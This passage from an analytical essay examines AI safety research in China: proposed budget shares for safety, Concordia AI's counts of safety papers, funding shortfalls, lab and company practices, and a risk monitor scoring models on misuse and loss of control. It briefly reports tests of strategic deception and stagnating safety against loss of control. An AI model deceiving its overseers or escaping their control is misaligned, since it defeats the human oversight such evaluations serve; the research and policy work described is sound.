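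The breadth of *anquan* makes relabelling even easier. The hypothetical developer with 3 million yuan of safety research could reach 10% by also counting 7 million yuan it already spends on content filters, without doing any new research. Such figures are hard to check from outside. One example is Ant Group's claim that nearly a fifth of its large-model technical staff work on ethics.

Computing power is easier to inspect than a budget, and Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one. That would help inspectors establish the total, but not whether a training run was for safety, so they would still need to see research plans and results.

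Another objection is that lack of money may not be what limits safety research. Fu Jie, a safety researcher then visiting the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told Sixth Tone in January 2024 that "we still don't know how to solve these safety problems." He also wanted better career prospects for people who work on them. A company can't fix either problem just by tripling its safety budget, and if there are too few trained researchers, suddenly raising safety's share of research spending to a third would probably waste a good deal of money.

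Yet Fu himself estimated that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety, partly because he couldn't get enough funding, especially from industry. Bengio and colleagues accept that technical work may not solve the problems in time, but argue that many of them have received comparatively little work, so more research may well make progress. This is a persuasive argument for more spending, but much less so for any particular percentage. Gan's model can't settle the matter because it assumes that computing power used for safety produces useful knowledge.

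### What became of the idea

Chinese officials had an early chance to hear the proposal. The day after the scientists agreed on the Beijing statement, they met senior officials and company heads, including Lee, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The officials were enthusiastic about the statement, but the account mentions discussion only of red lines and existential risks, not budgets.

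The closest Chinese policy proposal was for tax credits instead of a quota. Experts led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, included credits for work on safety and governance in their model AI law, Concordia AI reported in May 2024. The credits would make safety research cheaper without requiring anyone to do it. They would also give companies a new reason to label other spending as safety research, unless the tax office defined the term strictly.

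The model law was only a suggestion to legislators. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* concludes that a national AI law remained possible, but that policymakers did not treat it as urgent and seemed to prefer narrower rules. China's revised Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. In October 2026, *AI Safety in China* was still covering experts' draft AI laws, in the same issue as safety funding.

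The World AI Conference issued the Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. The plan calls for more investment in research on safety, transparency and interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers). It did not come from the central government, and Concordia AI points out that it names no government body to carry it out. Concordia AI also reports no percentage in the plan. No Chinese policy seems to have adopted a minimum share for safety research, though some more recent expert drafts may propose one.

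IDAIS also stopped naming a figure. In September 2024, Yao, Xue and both Zhangs signed its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* in Venice. The statement calls for global funds for independent safety research that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's AI research spending. This is vaguer than a third, and it no longer sets a share for individual developers. The 2025 Shanghai statement called for investment in systems that are safe by design, and Concordia AI's account of it gives no figure. In London in April 2026, the scientists asked governments to "fund sustained safety research" on safeguards against biological misuse, according to the text published by Tsinghua AIR, which gives no amount.

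## What paper counts, funding and company practice show

No public figures seem to show how much of Chinese AI spending goes to safety, so nobody can say how far Chinese developers are from a share of a tenth or a third. The available evidence is indirect and consists of paper counts, scattered facts about funding, and what companies promise and publish. It goes beyond the scientists' own statements, but much of it depends on Concordia AI, which counts the papers, tests the models and wrote a risk framework with Zhou Bowen's laboratory.

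### Growth in safety papers

Concordia AI's counts of Chinese papers on frontier safety have risen steeply since 2023.

| Period | Papers a month | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months to November 2023 | 6 | – |
| Half year to May 2024 | Nearly 15 | About 5 months |
| June 2025 | About 36 | About 13 months |
| April 2026 | 57 | About 15 months |

The first two figures are averages from the 2024 report. The last two are monthly figures from the July 2026 report, as EconoTimes gives them. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode about a visit in July 2026, the American host Nathan Labenz cites 50 to 60 papers a month from the same database, which fits the latest figure. The doubling times run from the middle of one period to the middle of the next:

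doubling time = months elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln (later count ÷ earlier count)

If the counts are comparable, Chinese safety output is still growing fast, but no longer at the pace of 2023.

The paper counts may not be fully comparable. In 2024 Concordia AI included preprints and papers with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, but only if they dealt with large models or with AI models for scientific research. It left out security topics such as protecting a model's weights from theft. It also left out safety work on smaller models, which is partly why it found so little research on interpretability. EconoTimes doesn't mention whether the 2026 report kept these rules. Labenz recalls the database showing only a couple of papers a month in 2023, not six, so Concordia AI may have revised its selection, or he may have been speaking loosely.

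The count could exaggerate the growth even if its rules stayed the same, because a researcher who switched from small models to large ones would enter it without doing any more safety work than before. Changes in the rules also affect Concordia AI's list of key research groups. The list shrank from 13 groups in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024, mainly because Concordia AI began to require at least three recent papers, even though the number of papers more than doubled. The 2026 list has 28 groups. The label "Chinese" is loose too, since the 2024 list included Microsoft's research arm in Asia, and researchers based in the United States did ByteDance's safety work.

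Still, a rule change probably doesn't explain most of the nearly fourfold rise in two years. The growth supports Andrew Yao's statement in Paris that China's safety teams are expanding. The Tsinghua college he leads also opened an AI safety hub in July 2026.

The 2021 claim that Chinese academics rarely pay attention to safety is out of date, at least for large models, because 20 of the 28 groups are at universities. The other 2021 claim, that China trails foreign safety research, probably still holds. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, judged China's safety field far less mature than America's in both technical work and policy. Paper counts are less conclusive. Labenz guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred comparable papers a month, which could be anywhere from about the same as China's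 output to several times as much.

Counting papers also gives a trivial paper the same weight as a breakthrough. In 2024, Concordia AI tried to assess quality by looking at the people who guided the research. In 8 of the 11 groups, at least one of these people had been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference or ranked in the top 2% of scientists in the field. Concordia AI called these measures incomplete and lagging. They reflect a researcher's whole career, and someone who excelled in computer vision may not do good work on controlling AI.

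Chinese AI publishing overall probably doesn't double every 15 months, so safety's share of papers has probably risen, though perhaps only from tiny to small. But papers are a poor measure of capabilities, because much of the progress comes from computing power and from engineering that companies never write up. The counts also cover only China, so they are an even weaker test of the claim Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan signed in *Science*, that safety research lags worldwide.

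### Money and people

In January 2024 Sixth Tone reported Concordia AI's finding that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research, through either National Natural Science Foundation grants or government plans and pilots. A new grant programme for the safety and evaluation of generative AI was then only a month old. In the same article, Fu Jie estimated that he spent under 30% of his time on safety. His estimate can't represent the whole field, but he added that many researchers relied on self-motivation or volunteered their time.

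China has no big grant programme for AI safety, but the state still funds some of the research. Universities and state-backed laboratories produce most of the papers, and they presumably pay many of the authors from general budgets that also cover other work.

Researchers outside those institutions are much worse off. In an October 2026 essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, which EconoTimes summarises, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers have "basically no money." Tsinghua's Institute for Philanthropy and the data firm Yishan Data estimated that donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, but they did not separate out AI safety, so the estimate can't confirm or refute his claim.

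Foreign donors can't easily make up the difference. A foreign nonprofit must either register an office in China or run temporary projects through a Chinese partner and send the money through the partner's bank account. Labenz found nothing in China like the American safety nonprofits, in which a few people can persuade one rich donor to back an unpopular idea for a decade. He thinks the Western field grew out of such groups. He also thinks Chinese universities took up AI safety faster than American ones did, but researchers at Chinese universities have institutional careers to protect.

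Elmgren and colleagues reported that, as of October 2025, CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website. An official of the state planning agency had publicly confirmed that the government backs it. But it is a coalition of existing institutions and leaves research and testing to members such as Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute.

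CnAISDA's lack of resources is therefore weak evidence of how much safety research China does, but better evidence of its priorities. Elmgren and colleagues conclude that Chinese policy puts frontier safety second to AI development and economic growth. This conclusion supports Huang Tiejun's doubt that people will ever put as much into dealing with the risks as into development. The funding evidence can't test Zhang Hongjiang's claim that investment in control is inadequate worldwide, but it doesn't suggest that China is an exception.

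### The laboratories in Shanghai and Beijing

Zhou's laboratory in Shanghai co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's 2026 report, which would be five or six a month at the April rate. The laboratory's earlier work includes SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical harm, and FLAMES, which tests whether models respect Chinese values such as harmony and meet ordinary standards of harmlessness.

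In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. Elmgren and colleagues call this a significant step because Chinese evaluators had previously done little work on strategic deception or the spread of biological and nuclear weapons. The laboratory ran its tests with software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

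This makes Shanghai AI Laboratory the strongest Chinese case of an institution working on both capabilities and safety. Yet *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of which Chinese bodies do the work of a safety institute, says the lab mainly aims to support the Chinese AI industry and contribute technical breakthroughs, so safety is not its stated focus. The one-in-ten figure is the lab's share of China's safety papers and doesn't show what share of its own budget goes to safety.

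BAAI, which Huang chairs, has contributed to AI safety more by hosting discussions than by producing research. Its 2023 conference was the first leading Chinese AI gathering to spend a full day on the risks of AGI, according to Sixth Tone. International cooperation became harder in March 2025, when the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The list allows non-commercial contact, but Elmgren and colleagues expect the listing to discourage such contact too.

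That can't explain why BAAI did little safety research before 2025, even though Huang had long been interested in the subject. A leader's concern about safety evidently doesn't reliably predict how much the institution studies it.

### Company promises and published tests

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments released by an industry alliance under CAICT. The text closely resembles the promises developers from around the world made at a summit in Seoul earlier that year. A second version appeared under CnAISDA in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation.

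Elmgren and colleagues noted that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round. A reader commented under their article that this is misleading. The commenter said the 2025 text was a plan for future work that companies had not yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they carried out the first commitments. If that is right, DeepSeek's absence means very little.

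Elmgren and colleagues found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their Seoul commitments by October 2025, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. Labenz still considered this a real failure in mid-2026. His best guess at the cause is that Chinese companies see standard-setting as the government's job and think publishing their own standards would be overstepping. Yao's remark that China was "closely following" the world on safety governance therefore fits the companies' commitments better than their actions.

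The government has sometimes put *anquan* ahead of speed. Labenz recounts that it kept companies from launching their chatbots for about six months in 2023 while officials wrote standards. This supports Xue's claim that China regulates quickly. But those standards were largely about political content, so the delay is little evidence of how the government approaches frontier risks.

Two figures on published safety tests differ but can both be true, because SemiAnalysis counted models and Concordia AI counted companies. SemiAnalysis found published results for 3.6% of the 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, and only nine models had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review. Concordia AI found that five of ten major companies had recently published a safety evaluation with a model, as Labenz reports. A company that released 90 models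 and published results for one would be included in Concordia AI's count, but only about 1% of its models would have published results.

The SemiAnalysis and Concordia AI figures both measure openness rather than research. The SemiAnalysis figure probably makes the companies look worse than they are, because many of the nine companies' 857 models must be variants of one another, and some date from before such disclosure was common. Concordia AI's figure is generous, since even the five companies did not publish an evaluation with every release.

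Staff numbers would be more useful, but there are few. The payments company Ant Group says nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff work on ethics, which would almost meet Kai-Fu Lee's target if taken at face value. But nobody outside the company appears to have verified the figure, and "ethics" could include privacy, fairness and content checks. Ant does have expertise in the field, since its staff led the writing of an international standard for testing the security of language models in 2024, but that doesn't make 20% a believable figure for safety research.

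ByteDance has been more specific. In October 2026 its research unit, Seed, created an "Alignment & Preparedness" team and began recruiting ten researchers for it, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Ten people would meet Lee's target only in a laboratory with 50 researchers, though the team may also take in existing staff. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) cites a Chinese report that no other frontier laboratory in the country had such a department. ByteDance already had a "Responsible AI" team that published safety papers, so whether the new team is the first of its kind depends on the definition. Even so, the 2021 complaint that industry concentrates on development and neglects safety remains much more accurate than the complaint about academics.

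DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for an outside test of its model, published in November as *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The terms protected the evaluator fairly well. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. However, DeepSeek chose the evaluator, and testing a finished model is a much smaller commitment than paying for research. *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column by Thorbecke (2026), argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as secondary. The moves by ByteDance and DeepSeek support that, but both are too recent to show a lasting change.

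### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI also tests models itself, which is the closest anyone has come to quantifying Zhou's graph. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, its platform's first report, on the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and four dangers: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. By July 2026 the platform covered 47 models and had added manipulation. It gives models a capability score and a safety score, each combining many test results.

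In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. A risk index can rise because models become more capable, even if safeguards get no worse. Concordia AI had also just launched a new version of the platform, so part of the rise could come from a change in the tests.

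The May result lends some support to scientists such as Zhang Bo and Zhang Hongjiang, who say that control is falling behind everywhere. But it measures how models behave, and it covers American models as well as Chinese ones. Stagnant scores could mean that there is too little research on loss of control, that the research hasn't worked, or that companies aren't using it.

Labenz concludes from the monitor that China is visibly below the 45-degree line, and he says people in Chinese AI don't much dispute this. He relies on a graph in which proprietary models, mostly American, sit on the line or slightly above it, while models that anyone can download, mostly Chinese, tend to sit below. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American safety organisation, told him much the same about which models resist misuse best. Anthropic sponsored the episode and is one of the two companies Labenz ranks highest, but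 he didn't produce either set of results.

The judgment is credible as a statement about safeguards but less reliable as a measurement of Zhou's law, because the position of the line depends on how Concordia AI scales its scores, and Labenz says he hasn't traced them back to what the models do. A single graph also can't show whether the gap is closing. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Chinese companies, because Concordia AI tests models through the developer's own service where it can, and the developer's consumer app may have extra filters. But people who download a model and run it themselves don't get the developer's filters.

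Labenz also warns against treating the result as a simple contrast between two countries. He thinks American companies would have only a slim lead over Chinese ones without OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise the American average.
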